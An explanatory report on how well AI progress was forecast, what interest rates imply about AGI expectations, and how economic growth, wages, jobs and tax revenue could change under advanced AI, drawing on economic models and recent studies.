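FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems with known answers, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests difficult programming. The programming result comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A score of 33% meant solving five of 15 problems, so the result is less precise than the percentage suggests. But the institute had previously found that experts and superforecasters also underestimated progress on three other tests. Cotra had given only a 20% chance that the time horizon would exceed about 40 hours by the end of 2026.

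Todd finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, and that AI experts underestimated it less. He says his own forecasts were wrong partly because, in early 2025, he didn't know whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so his forecasts fell between the faster and slower trends. He also misjudged how test scores rise. At low scores, going from 10% to 20% can take about as much progress as going from 2% to 4%, so a test that looks far from solved may soon be close to solved.

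Todd thinks company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and that someone who took their six-month predictions to mean six to 18 months would have done well. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is harsher. It marks as missed the predictions by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI would write 90% of code by 2025; by Sam Altman of OpenAI that agents would join the workforce that year; and by Elon Musk that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site had settled only five forecasts, chosen from the most prominent, so its overall success rate means little. Its verdicts are also compatible with Todd's view, because a leader's prediction that is a year too early misses its deadline but may still be closer than an expert's that is four years too late.

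### Do missed benchmarks mean missed AGI?

Todd expected FrontierMath to be nearly solved about five years after his forecast, but it took 13 months. AGI forecasts may not be off by the same factor, but if they were, LEAP's conditional median of 2050 would become roughly 2031.

That correction is too large, because many of the worst misses concern work that a computer can check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports an earlier forecast that time horizons on software tasks that are cheap and easy to verify would be about four times as long as on METR's tasks. The ratio turned out to be around 20. This is a reason to expect faster progress in programming and mathematics, but a much weaker reason to expect it in management or nursing.

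The economic forecasts support this caution. A forecaster who underestimated AI's abilities but correctly predicted its small economic effects must have overestimated how much a given level of ability would affect the economy. That forecaster should expect more capable AI sooner, but also a longer delay between good test scores and economic change. This is only weak evidence against short timelines, because Todd and others with short timelines also expected the economy to change little for now.

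Two of the misses are harder to dismiss. Customers paid far more for AI than forecasters expected, and they were paying for work rather than test scores, although $100 billion is only about a thousandth of world output. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027, partly because he expected it to be much worse at finding new ideas than at solving problems with known answers. That barrier was much weaker in mathematics than he thought, which is a reason to be less sure of similar barriers elsewhere. LEAP's dates should probably be some years earlier, though not as early as 2031.

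### What interest rates imply

Financial markets offer a different kind of forecast, because investors lose money when they are wrong. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued in 2023 that real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, would be much higher if investors expected transformative AI soon. They start from a standard equation in economics:

r = ρ + θ × g

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ measures how much people prefer spending now to spending later, g is the expected growth of consumption, and θ measures how quickly extra spending loses its value as people get richer. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, which pushes rates up. People who expect AI to kill everyone also have little reason to save, so that fear should raise rates too.

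Suppose ρ is 1% and θ is 1. With growth of 2% a year, the real interest rate is 3%. If investors were certain that growth would be 2% for five years and then 20% for the next five, average growth would be 11% and a ten-year bond would yield 12%. If they gave this boom only a 20% chance, the yield would be about 4.3%. That is less than a fifth of the way from 3% to 12%, because a safe bond is most valuable if people stay poorer, and investors accept a lower yield for that protection.

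Ten-year inflation-protected US government bonds yielded about 2% in 2025, which gives no sign that investors expected a boom. But that is also below the 3% yield for ordinary growth in the example, so we can't convert the yield directly into a probability of a boom. Other forces can easily hide the effect of AI. The same yield rose three percentage points from about −1% in 2021, largely because central banks were fighting inflation, whereas a 20% chance of a boom would add only 1.3 points in the example.

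Investors might also expect growth without expecting to share in it. Someone who fears losing a job to AI has a reason to save more, which lowers rates. And if most investors haven't thought seriously about AGI, the minority who have may not be able to move such a large market. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish's argument is still a useful challenge to that minority, who could profit by betting that rates will rise. But they would have to hold the bet until other investors agreed, and could lose money for years even if they were right. The 2025 yields also predate the mathematical breakthroughs and METR's report, so they don't reflect investors' reactions to either.

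## How much could economic growth accelerate?

In economic models of advanced AI, annual growth ranges from about 2%, the normal American rate, to a rate that rises without limit. The results differ mainly because economists disagree about how completely AI and robots would replace labour, and how much the tasks they couldn't do would hold back the rest of the economy. Economic data up to 2025 showed no sign that AI had begun to speed up growth.

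### Workers that money can buy

American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, even as electricity, computers and the internet arrived. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023, since revised), a review, explains why more machines haven't made growth faster. A second machine adds little if no worker is free to use it. A richer economy can build more machines, but it can't build more workers, so lasting growth depends on technology that makes each worker more productive.

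AI and robots that could do everything workers do would remove this limit, because the economy could use its output to make more workers as well as more machines. Similarly, for most of human history, extra food supported a larger population, which had more ideas and so produced still more food. This loop weakened when richer families began to have fewer children.

In the simplest model of a fully automated economy, growth depends on how quickly machines can pay for more machines:

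growth = share of output invested × annual output per dollar of machines − share of machines that wear out

If people invest 20% of output and 5% of capital wears out each year, growth depends on how much each dollar of capital produces. Today it takes about $2.50 of capital, together with workers, to produce $1 of output a year. If machines could produce as much per dollar without workers, the economy would grow by 0.20 × 0.40 − 0.05, or 3% a year. If the machines were twice as productive, it would grow by 11%, and if they were four times as productive, by 27%. So full automation doesn't guarantee fast growth while machines are expensive relative to what they produce. But if technology keeps improving them, the growth rate keeps rising, which economists call explosive growth.

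Limited natural resources would eventually slow growth, though Trammell and Korinek doubt this would happen soon. Resources earn less than 5% of all income, and people use less than one five-thousandth as much energy as Earth receives from sunlight. In a model where resources always earn 5% of income, growth settles at 20 times the rate of technological progress, so progress of 1% a year would give growth of 20% a year. Growth would slow sooner if resources became so scarce that their share of income rose.

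### When faster research is enough

AI might also speed up growth by doing research, even if people were still needed to produce most goods. In Trammell and Korinek's analysis, λ measures how much faster technology advances when more researchers work on it, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If AI did all research and people still did much of the production, growth would be explosive only if λ were greater than β.

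The best-known estimate of λ/β for the whole economy is about 1/3, which is much too low for automated research to cause explosive growth. It rises to about 3/5 if AI companies can copy their best AI researcher instead of relying on less talented ones. But λ/β may be about 5 for computer chips, and it seems to be above 1 for AI software, where it governs the feedback loop within AI research. Whether growth would become explosive therefore depends partly on how much better chips and software help the rest of the economy.

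The condition is easier to meet if AI also automates production, because better technology then raises output, which pays for more machines and more research. Growth becomes explosive if:

λ/β > 1 − α

Here α is the share of income that goes to capital, including machines and AI. At about today's share of 1/3, λ/β would have to be above 2/3 for growth to explode. If automation raised α above 2/3, the low estimate of λ/β, 1/3, would be enough. So in this model growth could explode while people still did some of the work. But the model assumes that enough capital can always make up for a shortage of labour.

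*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors. Progress in one makes research in the others more productive, and higher output pays for more research in all of them. Growth explodes if these effects outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on recent AI trends, fully automating software research and automating 5% of research in other sectors produces a "singularity", where output becomes infinite, within six years.

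No real economy could produce infinite output, so the six years are only a measure of how soon growth in the model becomes explosive. The low figure of 5% is more informative, because it means that AI might not have to spread far beyond software research before growth accelerated. But the simulation assumes that recent trends continue. Trammell and Korinek also point out that inventors learn from what happens when people make and use things. If research depends heavily on that experience, even many brilliant AI researchers would have to wait for the rest of the economy to provide it.

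### The arithmetic of weak links

Computers have improved much faster than incomes have grown. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, observes that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive, because someone still has to decide what to calculate. He calls such tasks "weak links" because they limit total output, as the weakest link limits the strength of a chain.

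*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) calculates how much richer an economy would become if some of its tasks cost nothing. The answer depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, even an infinite amount of some tasks can't replace the others.

Let F be the amount of work done on the tasks that will become free and R the amount done on the rest. Total output Y is then given by:

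Y^((σ−1)/σ) = a × F^((σ−1)/σ) + b × R^((σ−1)/σ)

The constants a and b reflect how important each group of tasks is. If the first group earns a share s of all income, the rest earn 1 − s. In competitive markets, that share equals:

1 − s = b × (R/Y)^((σ−1)/σ)

Now let F become infinite while R stays the same. The exponent is negative because σ is below 1, so the term with F shrinks to zero. The new level of output, Y′, is therefore given by:

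Y′^((σ−1)/σ) = b × R^((σ−1)/σ)

Dividing both sides by Y^((σ−1)/σ) turns the right-hand side into 1 − s, which gives the result:

Y′/Y = (1 − s)^(σ/(σ−1))

When σ is 0.5, this is 1/(1 − s). The table shows how many times larger output would be for different groups of tasks.

| Tasks that become free | Share of income | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
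| Half of all paid labour | 33% | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Half of all tasks | 50% | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| Nearly all tasks | 90% | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |

If σ is 0.5, free software would make the economy only about 2% richer. Making half of all tasks free would double output, and making 90% free would multiply it by ten. Most of the gain comes from the last few tasks, which are probably also the hardest to automate. These results depend heavily on σ, which economists can't measure precisely. Jones and Tonetti prefer 0.3, but some published estimates are above 1, in which case no task is essential and the tasks that haven't been automated no longer limit output.

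The formula may understate the gains because it holds everything else fixed. People who used to do the free tasks could move to the remaining ones. If half of all tasks became free and this move doubled the work done on the other half, output would rise fourfold when σ is 0.5. A task's current share of income can also understate the gains from automating it. Software earns 2% of income today, but AI that can write any program might use that ability to do accounting or design, which are counted in other sectors.

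The formula also gives only the total gain, not how long it takes. A doubling of output adds 2.3 percentage points to annual growth if it takes 30 years, but 15 points if it takes five. Growth could therefore be extraordinary for a few years despite weak links, but they make it likely to slow again unless AI also automates the remaining tasks.

### How soon AI could automate the weak links

To estimate how long this might take, Jones and Tonetti first measured past automation. They asked ChatGPT to list essential tasks in various American industries and estimate how much of each was automated in different years. By this measure, machines did 33% of tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Machines also improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than workers did at theirs. Without new automation after 1950, at least 87% of later productivity growth would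 not have happened.

Jones and Tonetti then simulated two futures in which automation produces new ideas and those ideas lead to more automation. In one, automation continues as it has in private business. Growth rises slowly to 2.5% by 2075, and people in 2060 are 13% richer than they would be with constant growth. In the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and output becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. If some do, growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve.

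These figures come from a preliminary March 2026 version of the study. In slides from May, Jones describes a second, faster scenario in which growth reaches 13%. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) dates this to 2040.

The low value of σ is one reason for the delay. Another is the pace of automation, x, which is the share of the tasks still done by people that machines take over each year. Jones and Tonetti's approximate condition for explosive growth is:

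(0.5% + x/(1 − σ)) / 3% > 1

With automation at its historical pace of 1.7% a year and a σ of 0.3, the left-hand side is just below 1. At the computer industry's pace of 4%, it is about 2. Raising σ to 0.5 at the historical pace gives 1.3, which is enough for an explosion, but by the paper's rough formula for timing, the explosion would take more than a century. The pace of automation therefore matters a great deal for anyone planning for the next decade.

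The measurement of past automation is also uncertain. If the true pace was half ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum advantage of machines over workers in private business falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. Even a perfect measurement would describe earlier machines, each of which could do only a narrow range of tasks.

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Dominic Coey (2026) mainly objects that the model spreads new ideas across all tasks in a fixed way, when companies would have a strong incentive to direct research at whichever tasks were holding them back. The model also treats ideas about AI like any other ideas, so it leaves out AI's ability to speed up its own development. AI might also change how productive research is, in which case past data would be a poor guide.

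Bayesian Investor expects general-purpose robots to be about as good as typical workers by around 2030, and growth of at least 30% by 2040. The remaining weak links would then mostly be constraints such as energy, and a shortage of human labour would no longer hold growth back. This seems too fast for physical work, because replacing even a tenth of the American labour force one for one would take about 17 million robots, and factories would have to be built to make them. But Bayesian Investor's objection to Jones and Tonetti would still hold if robots arrived in 2035, since the weak links would disappear much sooner than in Jones and Tonetti's slower future.

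Some tasks could also remain unautomated for a very long time without preventing explosive growth. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models companies that use data to automate more and more tasks, though the last ones take longer and longer. In the model, growth still becomes explosive once companies can also keep adding capital.

Economists from both sides worked together on *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), which compares three possible paths for the United States over a shorter period, up to 2030. They set σ at 0.5 and do not say how likely each path is.

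| Scenario | Share of tasks done with AI in 2030 | Output compared with no AI | Growth in the year to 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 4% | 1.6% higher | 2.4% |
| Substantial | 12% | 8.3% higher | 5.4% |
| Extreme | 30% | 32% higher | 15.4% |

Growth above 15% is therefore possible even if weak links strongly constrain growth, as long as AI spreads quickly enough. In the extreme scenario, AI more than doubles productivity on the tasks it affects, and 90% of its use replaces people instead of assisting them. The economy also needs 56% more capital than it would have without AI, a huge amount to add in under four years. On the other hand, the model leaves out rapid progress in robotics and some important forms of feedback between research and automation. Faster research adds less than 1% to the stock of ideas by 2030 in all three scenarios.

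### What economists and AI experts expect

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 leading economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. The survey ran from mid-October 2025 to the end of February 2026 and asked respondents for separate forecasts of AI progress and its economic effects.

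Participants assigned probabilities to three scenarios for AI in 2030. On average, economists gave 14% to rapid progress, 47% to moderate progress and 39% to slow progress. In the rapid scenario, AI is better than people at most mental and physical tasks. It can outperform every freelance software engineer and run a company as well as a competent chief executive, and robots can work in almost any home or factory. AI counts as having an ability only if it is as cheap and reliable as people are today.

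Taking all three scenarios into account, the median forecast in every group was growth of 2.5% a year. That is somewhat higher than typical official and private forecasts, which are about 2% for the next few years and 1.7% for the longer term. The table shows the median economist's expectations for the rapid scenario.

| Measure | 2030 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of adults working or looking for work (62.6% in 2025) | 59.1% | 55% |
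| Share of wealth held by the richest tenth of households | 75% | 80% |

The economists' median forecast for that scenario was growth of 3.5% a year, and experts as a whole expected about 4%. If the economy grew by 3.5% a year instead of 2.5%, it would be 25% larger by 2050. The economists attributed about half of the fall in labour-force participation, or roughly 10 million jobs, to AI. The richest tenth of Americans last held 80% of the country's wealth in 1939.

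The economists were very unsure about this scenario. Their 80% ranges for 2050 ran from 1% to 7% for growth and from 45.5% to 61% for participation. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of their written reasons, many expected slow adoption, shortages of energy and chips, or an ageing population to limit growth. Some thought growth could slow if many people stopped working.

Growth of 3.5% is low for a world in which machines can do nearly everything more cheaply than people. The weak-links formula gives a similar figure if σ is 0.3 and AI makes only half of all tasks free between 2026 and 2050, which would raise annual growth from 2% to about 3.2%. The economists must therefore have expected people to keep doing many tasks long after machines could do them, or something else to offset much of the gain.

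Karger and colleagues found that experts' economic forecasts differed mainly because they disagreed about the effects of very capable AI, and less because they disagreed about how fast AI would improve. Faster progress in AI therefore won't necessarily bring their forecasts closer together. Even if economists became certain of the rapid scenario, their median growth forecast would rise by only about one percentage point, from 2.5% to 3.5%.

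Participants also assessed six government policies and didn't expect any of them to change growth much. Economists thought retraining workers would add 0.2 percentage points to growth in 2030 in the rapid scenario and one point to labour-force participation. About 72% of them supported retraining. The economists expected that spending $120 billion a year on a "Manhattan Project" for AI would add no more to growth than retraining would.

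### Will companies take decades to adopt AI?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make the best-known case for slow adoption in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish between advancing AI, turning it into useful products, and adopting those products. To adopt them, companies have to reorganise work, train staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes, and in fields such as medicine they also have to satisfy regulators. Better AI models don't automatically make any of this faster.

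Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to take about as long as those of electricity, their main historical example. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. They gained much more once they rearranged their factories around many small motors, but that took decades.

They later accepted an important limit to this argument. In a November 2025 essay written with some of the people behind "AI 2027", they agreed that AI with fully human-level abilities would not be a normal technology if companies developed and deployed it this decade. They still doubt this will happen.

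The comparison with electricity may also be less useful for AI that can work as an employee. An AI agent might learn a company's procedures much as a new member of staff does and suggest improvements, whereas an electric motor couldn't suggest a better factory layout. New companies could also organise themselves around AI from the start and take customers from older ones. Both would speed up adoption, but companies would still need permits, customers' trust and new buildings.

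The available adoption figures are low but somewhat out of date. According to US Census Bureau data that Korinek and colleagues cite, 18% of American firms used AI in late 2025, and those firms accounted for 32% of employment, so large companies were more likely to use it. These figures don't measure how much of a firm's work involved AI, since a firm that uses it for one monthly report counts the same as one that uses it for everything.

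Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026, AI could affect about 14% of the economy's tasks and people used it about 10% of the time when doing those tasks, so AI was involved in about 1.4% of all work. That share would have to double about every 28 months to reach 4% by 2030, as in the modest scenario, and every nine or ten months to reach the extreme scenario's 30%.

AI companies' revenue has recently grown faster than that, which makes the extreme path hard to dismiss. But some of the revenue comes from programmers and other heavy users using AI more, which doesn't mean that AI is spreading to other kinds of work. New surveys of how many work hours involve AI would be a much better test than the number of firms that use it.

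### Signs of a take-off in economic data

Trammell and Korinek find no sign of an AI-driven take-off in data up to 2025. Growth was not rising, and computing's share of all capital was not rising sharply. They also cite a 2025 study by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, which found that language models had so far raised productivity only modestly. But Trammell and Korinek warn against being much reassured by this, because ordinary economic statistics would show few early signs of an explosion that begins inside AI research.

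Faster growth wouldn't prove that a take-off had begun. Investment in data centres can raise growth long before AI makes workers more productive, because GDP includes the value of new buildings and computers when companies make them. Suppose spending on data centres in a $30 trillion economy rises from $300 billion one year to $600 billion the next. This adds one percentage point to growth if everything is made at home, or half a point if half of the spending goes on imported chips, even if nobody ever uses the data centres. If spending then stays at $600 billion, it adds nothing to growth in the third year, and if it falls, it reduces growth.

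In slides published by the Bank of England, Korinek suggests looking for large flows of money, chips, talent and energy into the AI industry as early symptoms of a take-off. An investment bubble could produce the same flows. It would become easier to tell the two apart once spending on data centres stopped rising, because growth could then stay high only if the AI running in them made the rest of the economy more productive.

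## What would happen to jobs, wages and public finances?

AI that could do most work would probably make the world richer while reducing the share of income that people earn from their jobs. Economists disagree about whether wages would also fall. US payroll data up to June 2026 show no general loss of jobs, although employment of young people has fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI. A large shift of income from workers to owners would strain banks that lend against salaries and governments that depend on taxing pay. Countries with no AI companies would probably find it hardest to replace the lost tax revenue.

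### How automation destroys and creates work

Suppose a translation agency's typical job takes an hour of translating and an hour of discussing the text with the client. AI then does the translating almost for free. Each job now needs half as much human work, which economists call the displacement effect. But the agency can also charge less and may attract more customers, which is the productivity effect. The agency needs only half its staff if orders stay the same, but 50% more staff than before if orders triple.

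In the model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026), better AI raises wages unless it can replace workers much more easily than standard estimates suggest. Those estimates are a weak guide to AI that can talk to clients as well as do the work, because a firm's extra orders would then create no extra work for people.

### Why wages could rise and then collapse

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model what happens as machines approach that point. They divide all work into small tasks and assume that machines take over the ones that need the least computation first. The tasks complement each other, so the economy needs some of each. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, and we choose units so that there is one unit of labour, output and wages are:

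Y = 1 / (Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²)

w = (Y × (1 − Φ))²

Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do, and K is the amount of capital, meaning machines of every kind. The table shows the results with K fixed at 10.

| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
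| 100% | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

At first, the tasks left to people limit output, so an hour of work on them becomes very valuable. As more tasks are automated, people crowd into the few that remain, and wages fall. Once more than about 91% of tasks are automated, the formulas no longer apply, because there are too few human-only tasks to occupy everyone. Some people then do the same tasks as machines and are paid only what it would cost to use a machine instead.

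In reality, people also build more machines, which raises wages by making labour scarce again. The outcome therefore depends on how fast automation advances relative to investment. Korinek and Suh simulate this, starting from an economy where machines already do 61% of tasks and workers receive 66% of income. If automation continues slowly and some tasks always remain for people, wages rise indefinitely. If machines can do everything within 20 years, wages grow slightly and then collapse. If it takes five years, they collapse after about three. From their starting values, we calculate that wages end up 64% lower, even though the economy eventually grows by 18% a year.

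Two things could soften this result. Society might reserve some jobs for people, such as judge and priest, and labour would stay scarce if there were enough of these jobs. AI might also raise the productivity of everything, including human work. Productivity would have to rise 2.8-fold to return wages to their starting level, which would take 21 years at 5% growth a year.

### Restrepo's floor under wages

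Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, is more reassuring, arguing that total wages would never fall below their level before AI. If a small group of workers moved to an area without AI and worked as people used to, they would produce as much as before. If they had been earning less than the value of that output in the AI economy, the move would raise total output. But competitive markets already arrange production so that no such move can raise output, so wages must be at least as high as they were before AI.

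In Restrepo's model, wages would still shrink towards zero as a share of the economy. Nobody pays a worker more than it would cost to do the same work with computers, so wages have a ceiling, while output keeps growing with computing power.

That could take some time. Restrepo estimates that all the world's computers can perform about 10²¹ operations per second and that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. Even at the lower figure, eight billion brains together have 80,000 times the computing power of the world's computers. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) cites an estimate that the computing power used for frontier AI doubles every six months. If all computing power grew that fast, it would match that of all human brains combined in about eight years. By Restrepo's formula, workers could then still earn up to half of all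 income. Programs that need fewer operations than a brain would bring the date forward.

The two models differ mainly in what they compare future wages with. Restrepo compares them with wages in an economy that has no computing power. In the table above, the wage under full automation is the same as the wage with no automation, so his floor holds there too. Korinek and Suh start from an economy in which earlier machines have already raised wages, as they have in ours, and in their model wages collapse from that higher level.

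Restrepo also assumes that human skill and computing power are the only scarce resources. If people in the AI-free area also needed land, energy or minerals, they would have to outbid the AI economy for them, and he accepts that his argument would then fail. He thinks the damage would be limited, because AI would help expand the supply of these resources. Korinek and Suh are less optimistic. When they add a fixed resource that earns 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years even if automation is slow and never complete.

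Korinek and Suh's comparison seems more useful for the next decade or two, because people will judge their wages against what they earn now. Restrepo's argument is still a good answer to the common belief that work would become worthless as soon as a machine could do it.

Both results concern workers as a whole. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) divides them into three groups. As AI improves, pay rises faster than the economy for people who build it, such as machine-learning engineers. Pay rises in line with the economy for people whom AI helps but cannot replace; the paper's examples include doctors, teachers and managers. People whom AI can replace, such as customer-service staff and routine programmers, earn less than before even if they find other work. If AI could also do the work of doctors and managers, they would join this last group.

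### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most closely watched evidence on AI and jobs comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from the payroll company ADP. Its main sample follows the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do or help with.

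Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three groups. Their employment in the most exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other jobs. The gap was 15% in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap.

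Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of widespread job losses. Employment rose by 6% across the sample and by 4% in the most exposed occupations. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups at the start. Even if AI caused the whole gap, its effect would equal only about 1% of all jobs in the sample.

Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. Young workers' employment fell most in occupations where people use Anthropic's Claude mainly to do tasks for them, and did not show the same pattern where people use it mainly to help with their own work. This difference is the best reason to suspect AI, since a general downturn would not obviously affect the two groups of occupations differently.

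Critics have proposed several other causes. Fortune (2026) lists higher interest rates, excessive hiring by technology companies, remote work and the after-effects of the pandemic. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, blames a job market in which firms hire and fire few people. Such a market would hurt young people most, because they are looking for a first job.

The decline may also have begun too early for ChatGPT to have caused it. *Looking for the Ladder* (2026), by the Google economists Iscenko and Curto Millet, questions whether exposed jobs were doing fine until ChatGPT's release. *AI and jobs*, a commentary on their work, concludes that the decline began earlier. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) reaches the same conclusion by comparing the jobs that 2021 and 2022 graduates went into with those of earlier graduates.

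*Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, responds to the arguments about timing and interest rates, and their August update adds more evidence. Among firms in the sample since 2018, young workers' employment fell by 18 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed. That figure does not change after adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, and the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked. Exposed occupations went through unusual swings during the pandemic, but by November 2022 they had returned to about their earlier relative position, so the later fall was not just a return to normal.

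Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations with similar shares of graduates, the difference falls from 18 points to nine. When they also allow for interest rates and remote work, it falls to eight, which could be due to chance. Something other than AI may have reduced graduate jobs. But AI may also be best at the kind of knowledge that people learn at university, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect.

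The sample also isn't fully representative of the country. It includes only firms that stayed in the data throughout, and it overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. The gap is smaller in national surveys. Evidence from other studies is mixed. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) cites one study that found AI exposure was associated with employment growth in Europe before ChatGPT, and another that found AI adoption reduced employment across local areas of the United States.

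AI has probably made it somewhat harder for young people to enter exposed occupations, but it may account for much less than the full 19%. If AI is the main cause, the gap should keep growing as AI improves, whereas a gap caused by weak hiring should shrink when hiring recovers.

### Call centres in rich and poor countries

Customer service is one of the jobs that AI seems most able to take over. Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026) that the number of call-centre workers worldwide was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of chatbots. In the middle-income countries the firm studied, half of the workers who left their jobs found others in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay.

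In the Philippines, however, the industry is still growing. Outsource Accelerator's *AI boom is growing offshore call centers, not shrinking them* reports that employment there nearly doubled between 2016 and 2025, to 2 million. The industry's association says its firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to The Straits Times article *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (2026).

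The two trends are compatible if companies are moving work from expensive countries to cheaper ones. AI may help them do it. The economist Emma Harrington, quoted in a separate Fortune article (2026), argues that countries can trade labour more easily when language is less of a barrier. An earlier AI tool that translated listings on eBay increased international exports by 17.5%.

Growth in the Philippines therefore doesn't show that call-centre work is safe from AI. The industry there nearly doubled in nine years, growing by almost 8% a year, but 60,000 new jobs are only about 3% of the total. Growth may be slowing because of AI, or simply because the industry has become so large. The worldwide decline may also have causes other than AI, such as online self-service and the end of the pandemic's surge in calls.

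### The American labour share

In the third quarter of 2026, pay and benefits for US employees came to 49.6% of gross domestic income, the total income earned in the economy. International Business Times reports in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy...* (2026) that 2026 could be the first year since records began in 1929 in which this share is below half.

We would expect this fall in the labour share from the models of automation, but it is weak evidence that AI is the cause. The share had already been declining for decades, as Yango notes. It can also fall because profits grow faster than pay. If total income grows by 5% and employees' pay by 4%, a share of 50% drops to 49.5% although workers earn more. Companies that sell chips and computing power can make large profits from the construction of data centres before AI has replaced many people. The measure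 also leaves out the self-employed, so it is lower than the labour shares of about two-thirds that economists often use in models.

Average pay would be an even worse guide. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, Edhan and Hellman (2026) show that total labour income can shrink because fewer jobs are left for people, even while average pay in the remaining jobs stays the same or rises. A government that watched only average pay could miss this fall in income. Total pay, adjusted for inflation, and the number of people earning it would be better measures.

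### What a lower labour share does to tax revenue

Most governments tax income from work more heavily than income from capital. If they taxed nothing else, their revenue would be:

revenue/GDP = tL × sL + tK × (1 − sL)

Here sL is the labour share, tL is the average tax rate on labour and tK is the average tax rate on capital. Suppose tL is 25% and tK is 15%. With a labour share of 50%, the government collects 20% of GDP. If the labour share falls to 10%, it collects 16%. The government would still collect as much money as before if the economy were 25% larger, and fast growth could make it that much larger within a few years.

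But the government would also have to spend more. Suppose a fifth of adults lost their jobs and each received a benefit worth a quarter of the original GDP per adult. That would cost 5% of the original GDP, and the economy would now have to be 56% larger to pay for everything.

Profits are also easier to move than workers. If companies shifted half of all capital income to places where the government couldn't tax it, revenue would fall to about 9% of GDP. The economy would then have to more than double in size to bring in the original revenue, before paying for the new benefits. Governments could prevent some of this by agreeing on minimum taxes or by taxing sales, which are harder to move.

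### Taxing spending, profits or machines

*Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) recommends shifting taxes from work to consumption. Someone who lives on dividends pays no wage tax but would pay a consumption tax when they spend the money. A consumption tax at a constant rate has nearly the same effect as a tax on wages and existing wealth, and it doesn't discourage new investment.

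If consumer spending were 65% of GDP, a government would need a new consumption tax of about 6% to replace the missing 4% of GDP in the example above. The poor spend most of their income, so the tax alone would hit them hard. In Korinek and Lockwood's model, the government therefore pays everyone an equal sum from the revenue, so the system as a whole still helps the poor.

This approach can also be used to judge which AI taxes make sense. Some people propose taxing tokens, the small pieces of text that AI companies charge for. Korinek and Lockwood would tax tokens only when consumers buy them, in the same way as other purchases. Taxing a factory's use of AI, or AI chips, would discourage useful investment, so they would not do either while people still consume most of what the economy produces.

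They make an exception for what economists call rents, which are profits above the minimum investors needed to go ahead. If investors would have built a data centre for a return of 8% and it earns 30%, the government could tax the other 22 percentage points and the project would still have been built. In practice, it is hard to tell rents from a fair reward for risk. An investor who backs four AI companies and loses everything on three needs a huge return on the fourth to make up for the losses.

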